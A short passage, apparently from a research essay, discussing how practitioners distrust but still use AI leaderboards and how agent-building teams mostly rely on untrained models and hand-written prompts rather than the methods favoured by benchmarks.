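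Sadeghi and colleagues describe a similar paradox, in which all eight of their interviewees distrusted leaderboards but used them as a rough guide. But they coded only three people as using leaderboards to narrow their options. One researcher in natural language processing looked for topics that leaderboards covered badly, because novel work was easier to find there, so narrow benchmarks encouraged this person to research something else.

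Practitioners also improve agents with different methods from those that do well in research. Of Pan and colleagues' 20 teams, 14 used models without further training, and only one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. In the survey, 79% wrote prompts by hand, some with a model's help, while 9% used automatic prompt optimisers. Teams said that training took a lot of work and that they had to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Most benchmarks don't count this repeated work, because they test a method with one version of a model. A leaderboard that retested each method after a model upgrade, without letting developers retrain or retune it, would show which improvements last.
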